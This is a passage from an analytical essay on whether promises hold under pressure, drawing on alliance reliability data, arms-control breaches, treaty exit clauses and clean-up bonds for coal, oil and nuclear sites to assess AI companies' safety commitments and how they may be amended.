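| Period | Defence alliances tested by war | Honoured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
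| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

The rate before 1945 is lower than Leeds and colleagues' 74.5% partly because their figure also covers easier promises, such as not attacking a partner. The fall after 1945 is much larger, and some of it comes from how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted. They treat an ally as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, so a state that sends only weapons, money and advisers counts as having broken its promise. The dataset records two American violations in the Football War of 1969, because the United States had promised to defend both El Salvador and Honduras, which were fighting each other.

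The sample is also small, and the Arab League accounts for seven of the violations after 1945, though excluding them would raise the share honoured only to about one in six. Storm notes that newer data count New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War. That correction alone would raise the share honoured from 14% to 16%.

In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data to estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. They find lower reliability after the Second World War, especially for alliances with many members, but attribute the lower figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. Two-thirds is probably the best single estimate, but the size of the fall after 1945 is much less certain.

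### Why doubtful alliances are tested more often

All these figures leave out alliances that nobody attacked, including those that deterred every aggressor. An aggressor would rather attack a country whose allies look unreliable. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, which members would honour 90% of the time, and 20 doubtful ones, which they would honour 30% of the time. The average reliability is 78%. If aggressors test 5% of the firm alliances and 40% of the doubtful ones, they test four firm and eight doubtful alliances, and a researcher would find that states honoured only half of those tested.

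This problem is probably worse for the recent figures. According to Storm, war tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active from 1945 to 2003. The sample includes just five of America's 19 defence alliances, and NATO isn't among them.

Promises by AI companies have a different selection problem. A company that takes its promise lightly may spend less time on safety and so reach its capability threshold sooner, even though no aggressor decides which company's threshold to test.

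The selection problem makes alliances in general look worse than they are, but even on Leeds and colleagues' high estimate of reliability, states broke about a quarter of the promises that war tested. Political scientists Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, find that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege, rather than on democracy or shared values. That fits the idea of a self-weakening commitment, since a war can change both.

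### Five promises under pressure

The alliance figures can't show what happens when a breach is hard to see, or why particular governments failed to respond. The cases below include three arms-control promises, a promise to respect borders and one alliance.

| Promise | Breach or trigger | When outsiders knew | Who could enforce the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany keeps its forces out of the Rhineland (1919, renewed in 1925) | German troops enter in March 1936 | The same day | France, Britain, Italy and Belgium |
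| The Soviet Union gives up biological weapons (in force from 1975) | It expands a secret weapons programme | Suspicions by 1980, an insider's account in 1989 | Other parties to the treaty and the UN Security Council |
| North Korea forgoes nuclear weapons (1985) | It conceals plutonium production | 1992 | The Security Council and the United States |
| Russia respects Ukraine's borders (1994) | It invades in 2014 and again in 2022 | Within days in 2014, beforehand in 2022 | The Security Council, the United States and Britain |
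| The United States helps to defend Taiwan (1954) | China attacks islands held by Taiwan in August 1958 | The same day | Mainly the United States itself |

### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles banned German troops and fortifications from the Rhineland, the part of Germany bordering France and Belgium. Germany accepted the ban voluntarily in the Locarno treaty of 1925. Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement by promising immediate help against a flagrant breach, but only once each was satisfied that the breach was an act of aggression and required immediate action.

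On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland and announced it to the German parliament, so there was nothing to detect. The council of the League of Nations formally found a breach twelve days later, but nobody forced the troops to leave.

Each possible enforcer had a reason to hold back. French generals overestimated the German force and said expelling it might require general mobilisation, which a caretaker government facing an election did not want to order. Italy was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia and had little wish to help the countries imposing them. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat but believed the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour, so they wanted to delay a confrontation until Britain had rearmed.

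The guarantee was itself a conditional commitment, triggered by Germany's breach. German rearmament made the breach possible and the guarantee more dangerous to honour, so it raised g for Hitler and lowered r. Better detection of the breach could not have encouraged France to act, though more accurate intelligence about the weakness of the German force might have.

Two years later, in 1938, France also abandoned its promise to defend Czechoslovakia. Omar Al-Ubaydli notes in a column for Semafor that the obligation required the League to act first. The League had not acted, which gave France an excuse to withhold help.

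### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then greatly expanded its own programme and hid it in a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

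In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government raised its suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders could not visit the laboratory to check. Firmer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

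For most of this period the main problem was detection, but weak evidence also made a response less likely. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to make a convincing case led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. He adds that governments must also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishment. Neutral inspectors would have made that excuse harder to use, so better detection can raise r as well as d.

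It might still not have raised r enough. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States challenged Mikhail Gorbachev in private and avoided a public accusation, while they wanted his cooperation on German reunification and cuts in nuclear weapons. The United States also could not easily restore the earlier balance, because it had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and saw little value in rebuilding them. Britain, the United States and Russia began a joint process in 1992 to settle the remaining doubts. Roberts still had doubts about Russian compliance nine years later.

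### North Korea's nuclear programme

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It had declared separating a small amount of plutonium once, but within months the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

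The inspectors had done their job, and the agency reported North Korea to the Security Council. In May 1993 the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China opposed them, and neither China nor Russia would have supported a war. An American strike on the reactor could have provoked an attack on Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Many of the treaty's other members had little at stake. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian states were just as indifferent to Iraq's weapons.

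The United States negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, thought sanctions had played an important part in persuading North Korea to agree. The freeze held for eight years, so detecting the breach led to a useful result even though nobody punished it.

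The arrangement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Its right to withdraw was disputed, but the dispute did not slow the programme. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017. Each step towards a bomb made a military response more dangerous, so the breach itself made enforcement less likely.

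### When punishment doesn't depend on compliance

The Security Council acted far more forcefully against Iraq. It authorised states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and after an American-led coalition did so in 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors enforced the order, backed by the threat of sanctions and bombing. Roberts describes how the Council became less united during the 1990s, as some permanent members became eager to resume the oil trade. American leaders also hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, even if the inspectors found no banned weapons.

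A state that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. Suppose others punish cheating with probability q and compliance with probability p, and punishment costs the state L. The threat then deters cheating only if (q − p) × L ≥ g, where g is the gain from cheating. If others punish cheating 90% of the time and compliance 80% of the time, a penalty of 100 deters a state only when it would gain 10 or less by cheating.

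In 2001 Roberts cited reports that Iraq was developing such weapons again. The United States and its allies invaded two years later. Their investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological ones years before. Better detection would have mattered a great deal, because it could have shown that Iraq was mostly complying. People who think response is the only problem tend to forget this use of verification.

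### The Budapest Memorandum in 2014 and 2022

Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, though Moscow kept control over their launch. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments, but the United States and Britain did not promise to fight for Ukraine.

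Ukraine transferred the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia's promise had to hold indefinitely afterwards, when Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014, using soldiers without insignia. Vladimir Putin at first denied that they were Russian, but few governments believed him, and he stopped denying it in April. The 2022 invasion was even less hidden, because the United States had publicly warned of a full invasion for months. In both years, Russia vetoed draft Security Council resolutions against its actions. When Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in 2014, Russia's foreign minister declined to attend.

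Russia's veto blocked only the Security Council. The United States and European countries imposed limited sanctions in 2014, when several European countries depended on Russian gas. In 2022 they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, but they still refused to send their own forces to fight a nuclear-armed state.

Governments did punish Russia's breach in 2022, and the response hurt Russia. But a penalty deters only if the state considering a breach expects it. Governments imposed most of this one after the invasion, and Putin had reason to expect something closer to the mild response of 2014. He may also have wanted control of Ukraine so much that his gain from the breach, g, would have outweighed the penalty even if he had forecast it accurately.

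### A promise the United States kept in 1958

America's 1954 treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan left many ways to avoid fighting. In response to an armed attack, each side would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", but the treaty didn't state how, when or on what scale. It also didn't clearly cover Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that the Nationalists held near the Chinese mainland. In 1955 Congress authorised the president to defend such territories if he judged this necessary to protect Taiwan.

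China began shelling the islands on 23 August 1958 and soon blocked their supplies. By 6 October it had fired almost 475,000 rounds at Kinmen, killing 489 soldiers. According to Storm, the United States supplied howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted supply convoys and made plans that included possible nuclear attacks. The blockade had failed by late September. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October on condition that the American escorts stopped. It later resumed shelling, but only on odd-numbered days.

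The attack made the promise much more dangerous to keep, but it also meant that breaking the promise would do more damage. A third of Taiwan's forces were on the islands, and American officials believed losing them could bring down a government they wanted as a barrier to communism. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had publicly linked the islands to the defence of Taiwan, so standing aside would have embarrassed the United States in front of its other allies. In the 1936 crisis, by contrast, British leaders believed they would gain by waiting.

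Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's dataset nevertheless records 1958 as a violation because American forces did not join the fighting on the required scale. That seems too harsh for a vague promise to "act", especially since the help succeeded, and it is a good reason to treat the 14% figure as too low.

### Which failures better detection could have prevented

Most of the four broken promises in the table failed more because of weak responses than because breaches were hidden. Only the Soviet one failed mainly because outsiders couldn't establish the facts. Governments knew about the Rhineland and both invasions of Ukraine almost immediately or in advance. In North Korea, inspectors found the early discrepancies, though the later uranium programme stayed hidden for longer.

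How hard a state tries to hide a breach is a clue to what it fears. Hitler announced his because he expected France and Britain to accept it. The Soviet Union built a network of false civilian institutes, which suggests that it feared the consequences of exposure. Inspection probably helps most against states that work this hard to hide a breach, provided inspectors can find it. Russia's brief denial over Crimea seems to have had a more limited purpose, since a few weeks of official doubt were enough to make a quick response harder.

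Embedded evaluators in AI companies would mainly raise d. Like the inspectors in North Korea, they might find a breach promptly and then depend on others to respond. If they can report only to directors who would lose money by stopping a model, r could remain low no matter how good their access is.

### What famous cases can prove

A list of famous cases will contain too many failures to respond to breaches, because successful enforcement is often dull. New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) describes how postwar observers came to see the 1936 crisis as the lost opportunity to stop Hitler, a view Winston Churchill encouraged in his memoirs. If Germany had withdrawn after a French threat, far fewer people would have heard of the crisis.

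Hidden breaches distort the list as well. Suppose states commit 100 breaches, 50 openly and 50 secretly, and only ten of the secret ones are ever discovered. Historians would know of 60 breaches and conclude that about 17% were secret, when the true share was half. The Soviet programme might have remained unknown if Pasechnik had not defected.

The Rhineland is enough to show that a clear, immediately visible breach can go unpunished, so verification doesn't guarantee that a promise will hold. The cases can't establish how often this happens. The alliance studies are better for that because they start from lists of wars instead of famous failures, but they concern promises whose breach is usually obvious.

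Researchers could study arms control in a similar way by starting from the treaties. Roberts counts more than 30 arms-control measures that the United States joined between 1961 and 2001. Checking all of them would include the quiet successes and the minor disputes that governments settled, but would still miss undiscovered breaches.

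## Do rules on leaving hold when a party has reason to leave?

Many promises end without a breach because the party that made them leaves lawfully. Anthropic's board did this when it rewrote the company's pause commitment. In the earlier test, q × L ≥ g, a lawful exit brings the chance of formal punishment close to zero, so the terms of exit largely determine how well the promise holds under pressure. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that a state faces different sanctions and reputational damage for leaving a treaty than for breaking it. Leaving still has consequences, as Schmidt found in a study of treaties registered with the United Nations. After a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it.

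A notice period is the time between when a party announces that it is leaving and when its duties end. A "supreme interests" clause lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its most important interests. Suspension pauses a party's duties without ending its membership. An escalator clause lets the parties exceed their limits if an outsider builds more. Similarly, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them.

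| Agreement | Terms of exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later |
| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | An escalator clause | The parties raised their limit on battleships in 1938 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Supreme interests and six months' notice | The United States left in 2019 |
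| New START (2010) | Supreme interests and three months' notice, with no suspension clause | Russia declared a suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Six months' notice for any stated reasons, but no exit during a war | Five members left in peacetime, and Ukraine declared a suspension in wartime |

### Battleships and the escalator clause

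The Washington treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed the United States and Britain. When Japan gave notice that it would leave, its rivals had two years to prepare, and Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. A battleship took about four years to build, so Japan could not gain a decisive lead before the others responded. An AI company can train a new model in months, so two years' notice might span several generations of models.

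Britain, the United States and France then agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan refused to join, and in 1938 it would not say whether it was building anything larger. The three countries used their escalator clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was secretly building ships of about 64,000 tons. The clause preserved the agreement by loosening the limit, as a cartel preserves its agreement in a boom by lowering its price, but it gave Japan no reason to build less.

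### Leaving and suspending nuclear treaties

A supreme interests clause demands less than its wording suggests, because each state judges its own interests. North Korea cited its supreme interests when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, and both governments said they were suspending their obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned.

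The US exit was partly a punishment for Russia's alleged breach, but it freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. American officials also had reason to leave because China had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles. An escalator clause might have let the United States respond to China without ending Russia's obligations, but the treaty had none.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia could have left on three months' notice. Instead, in February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced a suspension, which the treaty did not provide for. Russia said it would respect the limits, but it refused to resume inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, and no longer shared data about its forces. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld data too. The suspension made a breach harder to detect,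 while Russia could still say it was keeping the main promise. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so neither side had to withdraw.

### The Ottawa convention's wartime lock

The Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use them. They may leave on six months' notice, but a member that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. This rule addresses the trigger problem directly because it prevents withdrawal when a state most wants to leave.

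During the negotiations, one state proposed letting members use mines under "exceptional circumstances" for their national security, according to Maslen and Herby (1998) in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. The others rejected this because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, an opt-out clause was one of the United States' conditions for signing, and the other countries refused that as well.

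But the negotiators made it easier to leave in peacetime. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) that an early draft contained a supreme interests clause. The final text requires only that a state fully explain its reasons, whatever they are. A notice period can also give a state time to reconsider, as when Eritrea gave notice of withdrawal in July 2023 and changed its mind by October.

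### Why five countries left before any war

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. None of the five was at war. *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, argues that they had seen that Ukraine could not leave the convention and wanted to leave while they lawfully could. Justinas Žilinskas, a Lithuanian law professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Leaving Ottawa* (2025) that, according to various assessments, Russia would be able to attack a country on NATO's eastern flank within two to five years. On those estimates, Lithuania had time to leave, since the notice period is only six months.

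A rule that keeps states from leaving a ban during a war can make them leave sooner, while still at peace. Suppose membership brings a state goodwill worth 10 a year. If war came, being bound by the ban would do the state harm equal to 30 if it could leave after six months, but 200 if it had to wait for the war to end. Each year the state decides whether to stay, and for simplicity, notice of withdrawal takes effect at once in peacetime. The state should then leave once the chance of war in the coming year exceeds 5%, compared with a third if the rule didn't exist.

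The lock was probably not the only reason for these withdrawals. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, four of the five governments said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They might have left even without the lock, since an army can make better use of mines if it has trained with them before a war.

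Watts sees such exits as a normal part of the law of war, because states accept limits that suit their security and reconsider them when their security changes. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* replies that the ban was meant to hold whether or not a member was in danger. Watts is right that the five countries broke no rule, but anyone who relied on them not to use mines in a war with Russia has lost that assurance, as people who relied on Anthropic's pause commitment lost theirs.

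Under the Ottawa convention, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A state that leaves doesn't get its old mines back. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing new ones, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). A promise that makes a party destroy something can therefore slow it down even after it leaves. A company that promises only to pause later wouldn't face this delay if it withdrew, because it would have nothing to rebuild.

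### Ukraine's suspension during the war

Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal from the landmine convention while it was fighting Russia, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention. It cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in rare cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the landmine convention trusting Russia's promise in the Budapest Memorandum not to attack, a promise Russia later broke.

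Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) sets out the main objections to the suspension. A ban that applies "under any circumstances" has to apply in war, and the convention forbids members to make exceptions for themselves. Ukraine knew when it joined that it might one day fight a war, even if it didn't foresee this one. Human Rights Watch also cites a legal commentary that says the rule on changed circumstances doesn't cover the outbreak of hostilities between states.

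Robert Kolb, an international lawyer, examines a better argument for Ukraine in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). If a state may leave a treaty, it should also be able to take the milder step of suspending it. But Kolb points out that the suspension would then have to meet the conditions for leaving, so it could not take effect until the war ended. He is less sure about Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. He thinks the war might qualify under it, although no international tribunal has accepted an argument based on the article since that convention took effect. He concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the mine ban convention immediately by its own decision under either argument.

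Switzerland, Norway and several other members formally objected. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine "to further engage" with it. The meeting imposed no penalty, and few governments would have wanted to punish a country fighting off an invasion.

The lock kept Ukraine legally bound, but it probably didn't stop Ukraine from using mines. Watts notes that in 2024 Ukraine still said it was fully complying and was investigating alleged use by its own forces. Late that year, the United States said it would supply Ukraine with mines. UN News (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones, although the extent was unclear. The lock may have made Ukraine more cautious, at least until 2025, but nobody can observe how many mines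 Ukraine would have laid without the convention.

### Why states want a way out

A treaty with no exit may attract fewer members. Suppose a state gains 5 from a treaty in an ordinary year but loses 60 in a crisis, and there is a 10% chance of a crisis each year. On average it would lose 1.5 a year, so it doesn't join. If it can leave in a crisis and lose only 20, it gains 2.5 a year on average and joins. For the same reason, states may accept more demanding duties if they can leave. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau argued in *Exit, No Exit* (2010) that states choose exit terms deliberately, to suit the problem a treaty is meant to solve.

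Helfer adds that exit can both weaken and support cooperation. A state that leaves openly may discredit the treaty, but it also shows more respect for the rules than one that stays and cheats in secret. An ordinary treaty that works for many years may be worth having even if it loses a member in a rare crisis. With a self-weakening commitment, other people most need the commitment to hold during the crisis. Allowing easy exit may still be worthwhile if the quiet years produce something lasting, such as destroyed stockpiles.

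### How Anthropic can change its policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board still needs only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. By contrast, Finland's exit from the Ottawa convention took effect 284 days after the government had decided to prepare for it. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament* (2025) describes a public consultation, a vote in parliament and a decision by the president, all before the six months' notice began.

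Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026, and three of the revisions changed the wording of a capability threshold. Frequent revision isn't always a bad sign, since one of the four gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A good amendment rule would let a company strengthen its policy immediately but make it wait before weakening the policy.

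In the table below, a company has promised to pause until its safeguards are ready, which will take four years from the trigger. The table shows what happens if the company tries to drop the promise two years before the trigger or on the day it occurs.

| Amendment rule | It acts two years before the trigger | It acts on the day of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | It never has to pause | It never has to pause |
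| Six months' notice | It never has to pause | It pauses for six months |
| Three years' notice | It pauses for one year | It pauses for three years |
| Outside veto | It pauses for four years unless the veto holder agrees to the change | The same |
| Freeze starting a year before the trigger | It never has to pause | It pauses for four years |

A notice period keeps a company bound only if it is longer than the company's advance warning that the commitment will take effect. If the next thresholds were still two years away when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, six months' notice would have run out before they were reached. Three years' notice would have kept the commitment in force, though Anthropic might never have made it on those terms. Even a short notice period gives employees, customers and legislators time to object. It also makes a change without notice a clear breach, which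 is easier to punish than an amendment the policy allows.

An outside veto would apply no matter when the company sees the trigger coming. The trust must already approve some Risk Reports, so Anthropic could also require its approval for changes that weaken the policy. The veto holder would also have to decide which changes count as weakening. For example, Anthropic presented its July change to the threshold for automated research as a better statement of what it had meant, but a critic could say the change raised the threshold for the same duty.

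A freeze would forbid the company to weaken its policy once a threshold was near. As with the Ottawa lock, the company could escape by changing the policy before the freeze began or by declaring a suspension during it. Changing the policy early would be harder if the required notice period were longer than the warning the company was likely to have that a threshold was near. To discourage a suspension, the company could post a large bond that it would forfeit if it resumed work during the freeze.

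## Does money set aside survive the failure of the firm?

A bond can hold a company to its promise only if someone can still collect the money when the company is in trouble. AI companies have no record to judge this by, but mining companies, oil drillers and reactor owners have long had to guarantee the cost of cleaning up their sites. Many of those sites close because they no longer make money.

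### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine. Before a company starts mining, it must give the regulator a guarantee large enough to pay for the restoration if the company doesn't do it. Most companies buy a surety bond or hand over collateral. States may also accept a self-bond, in which the company simply promises to pay.

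According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, a company must have a history of solvency and one further sign of financial strength to self-bond, such as a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

A self-bond loses its value when the company that issued it fails. Self-bonds are capped at a quarter of the company's net worth, which makes the timing worse. Suppose a company with a net worth of $2 billion has $500 million of self-bonds, the most it is allowed. If coal prices collapse and its net worth falls to $200 million, the cap falls to $50 million. The company must then find $450 million of outside cover just when sureties are least willing to sell it.

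When federal regulators approved self-bonding in 1983, they reasoned that some companies were so sound that bankruptcy was unlikely. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Together they had about $2 billion of self-bonds.

In 2015 Wyoming found that Alpha no longer met the conditions for vouching for itself. The state ordered the company to find other cover for the $411 million it had self-bonded there, but Alpha entered bankruptcy without doing so. Under the rules, Alpha then had to stop mining and restore the land. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid guarantee because it thought a company with income was more likely to restore the land. In return, the state got a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the sum promised, if Alpha was liquidated.

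Arch got a similar deal, with $75 million to cover more than $450 million, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016). Peabody, still solvent at that point, had self-bonded $1.47 billion of roughly $2 billion in future clean-up costs. Investors worried that having to buy surety bonds could push it closer to bankruptcy, and it filed two months later.

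Wyoming's decision was defensible, since shutting Alpha's mines might have left the state with the whole bill. But any regulator in that position will be tempted to waive the rule, because enforcing it could cause the failure that the guarantee was meant to cover.

Taxpayers did not have to pay off the self-bonds. Alpha replaced its Wyoming self-bond about 17 months after the order, and by October 2017 the Interior Department reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or would do so. The companies had reorganised and kept mining, so nobody found out how much land $61 million would have restored. GAO noted in February 2026 that Congress had still not abolished self-bonding.

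### Coal guarantees that regulators collected

Regulators collected more than 450 guarantees from coal companies between mid-2007 and mid-2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Officials did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. If the unknown cases turn out like the others, about 70% of the guarantees will have been large enough.

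A mine in Utah shows why it matters whether money is set aside before the operator fails. The state held $445,000 for the site. The operator stopped mining in 2012 and went bankrupt in 2013. A year later, the state recalculated the cost and asked for about $195,000 more. The operator never paid the increase, but the state could still collect the original $445,000, which it expected to be enough. After a similar review found a $5.7 million shortfall for a mine on Navajo land, the operator paid it.

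The guarantee excludes some costs by design. Regulators may not approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the guarantee doesn't include the cost of treating it. If the pollution appears anyway, it tends to be late in the mine's life, when the operator may be unable to pay.

### Oil and gas wells with bonds from the 1950s

Companies that drill on federal land must post a bond before they start. These bonds don't depend on the company's balance sheet the way a self-bond does, but for decades they were far too small. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, lists the old minimums: $10,000 for one lease, set in 1960, and $25,000 for all of a company's leases in a state or $150,000 nationwide, both set in 1951. Nobody adjusted them for inflation, which would have raised the 1951 figures about twelvefold by now.

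A blanket bond also provides less money per well as a company adds wells. A $150,000 bond provides $15,000 per well for a company with ten wells and $1,500 for one with a hundred. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the average bond per well fell from $2,207 in 2008 to $2,122 in 2018. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees the wells, puts the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the site at $71,000. The average bond covers about 3% of that cost, so an operator that forfeits the bond instead of doing the work saves almost $69,000 per well on average.

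The bureau identified 89 newly orphaned wells, which no solvent operator will clean up, between July 2017 and April 2019. At the average figures per well, cleaning them up would cost about $6.3 million, and bonds would cover about $190,000 of that. Taxpayers cover most of such shortfalls. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Oil Well Bonds Won't Cover Cleanup Costs, GAO Says* (2019) reported that about 84% of the bonds were probably too low. By the end of 2021, officials knew of at least 15,913 orphaned wells on federal and tribal land, and that year Congress set aside $4.7 billion to plug orphaned wells across the country.

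The Interior Department raised the federal minimum bonds in 2024 to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and stopped accepting nationwide bonds. Even $500,000 covers only about seven average wells. The minimums are still much lower on tribal land. GAO found that tribes disagreed about raising them, and several feared that larger bonds would drive companies away. Governments that compete to attract AI companies would have the same worry.

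### Nuclear trusts that fill while the reactor runs

Owners of American nuclear reactors must set aside money in advance to dismantle them, usually in a trust outside their control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum for each type of reactor and requires owners to adjust it every year for the cost of labour, energy and waste disposal. Owners report on their funds every two years, or every year once a reactor is within five years of closing. They must correct any shortfall by the next report.

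NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) gives the latest results.

| Reactors | Number | Money in trust at the end of 2024 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 94 | About $84 billion | No shortfalls |
| Being dismantled | 23 | About $11.5 billion | All had enough money or provided further guarantees |

Earlier reviews found funding gaps. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018) reports that three Illinois reactors fell short of the minimum in 2015 but met it two years later, and that a closed Pennsylvania reactor was $35 million short. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) says the NRC's inspector general judged the agency's oversight of the trusts adequate but open to improvement.

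A finding of "no shortfalls" doesn't mean that a fund already holds the full cost of decommissioning. The NRC acknowledges that its required minimum is not the actual cost, though it expects the minimum to cover most of it. For the first unit at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* projects a fund of $415 million when work begins, against an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC doesn't automatically call this a shortfall, because owners spend the money gradually and the rest keeps growing. The plan therefore depends on waiting and on decades of decent returns. At 2% a year after inflation, with no withdrawals, the fund would take about 40 years to reach $921 million.

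The trusts have been through at least one serious bankruptcy. Beaver Valley's owner, FirstEnergy Solutions, filed in 2018 and emerged in 2020 with its trusts still in place. But its reactors kept running, so the trusts did not have to pay for dismantling them while the company was insolvent.

Many reactor owners also have an advantage that few other companies share, because they are utilities whose regulators let them add the cost to electricity bills. One of the NRC's tables describes charges that customers can't avoid and that rise to cover any shortfall. The good record is therefore partly due to these charges, and a trust that relied on an ordinary company's profits might do worse.

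### What courts do when the money isn't there

If a firm fails without enough money set aside, a court must decide whether what is left goes to the clean-up or to the creditors. In 1981 Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, went bankrupt with about 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with toxic PCBs at two sites. The bankruptcy trustee abandoned both sites because they were worth less than nothing. At the New York site, he removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million cleaning up that site.

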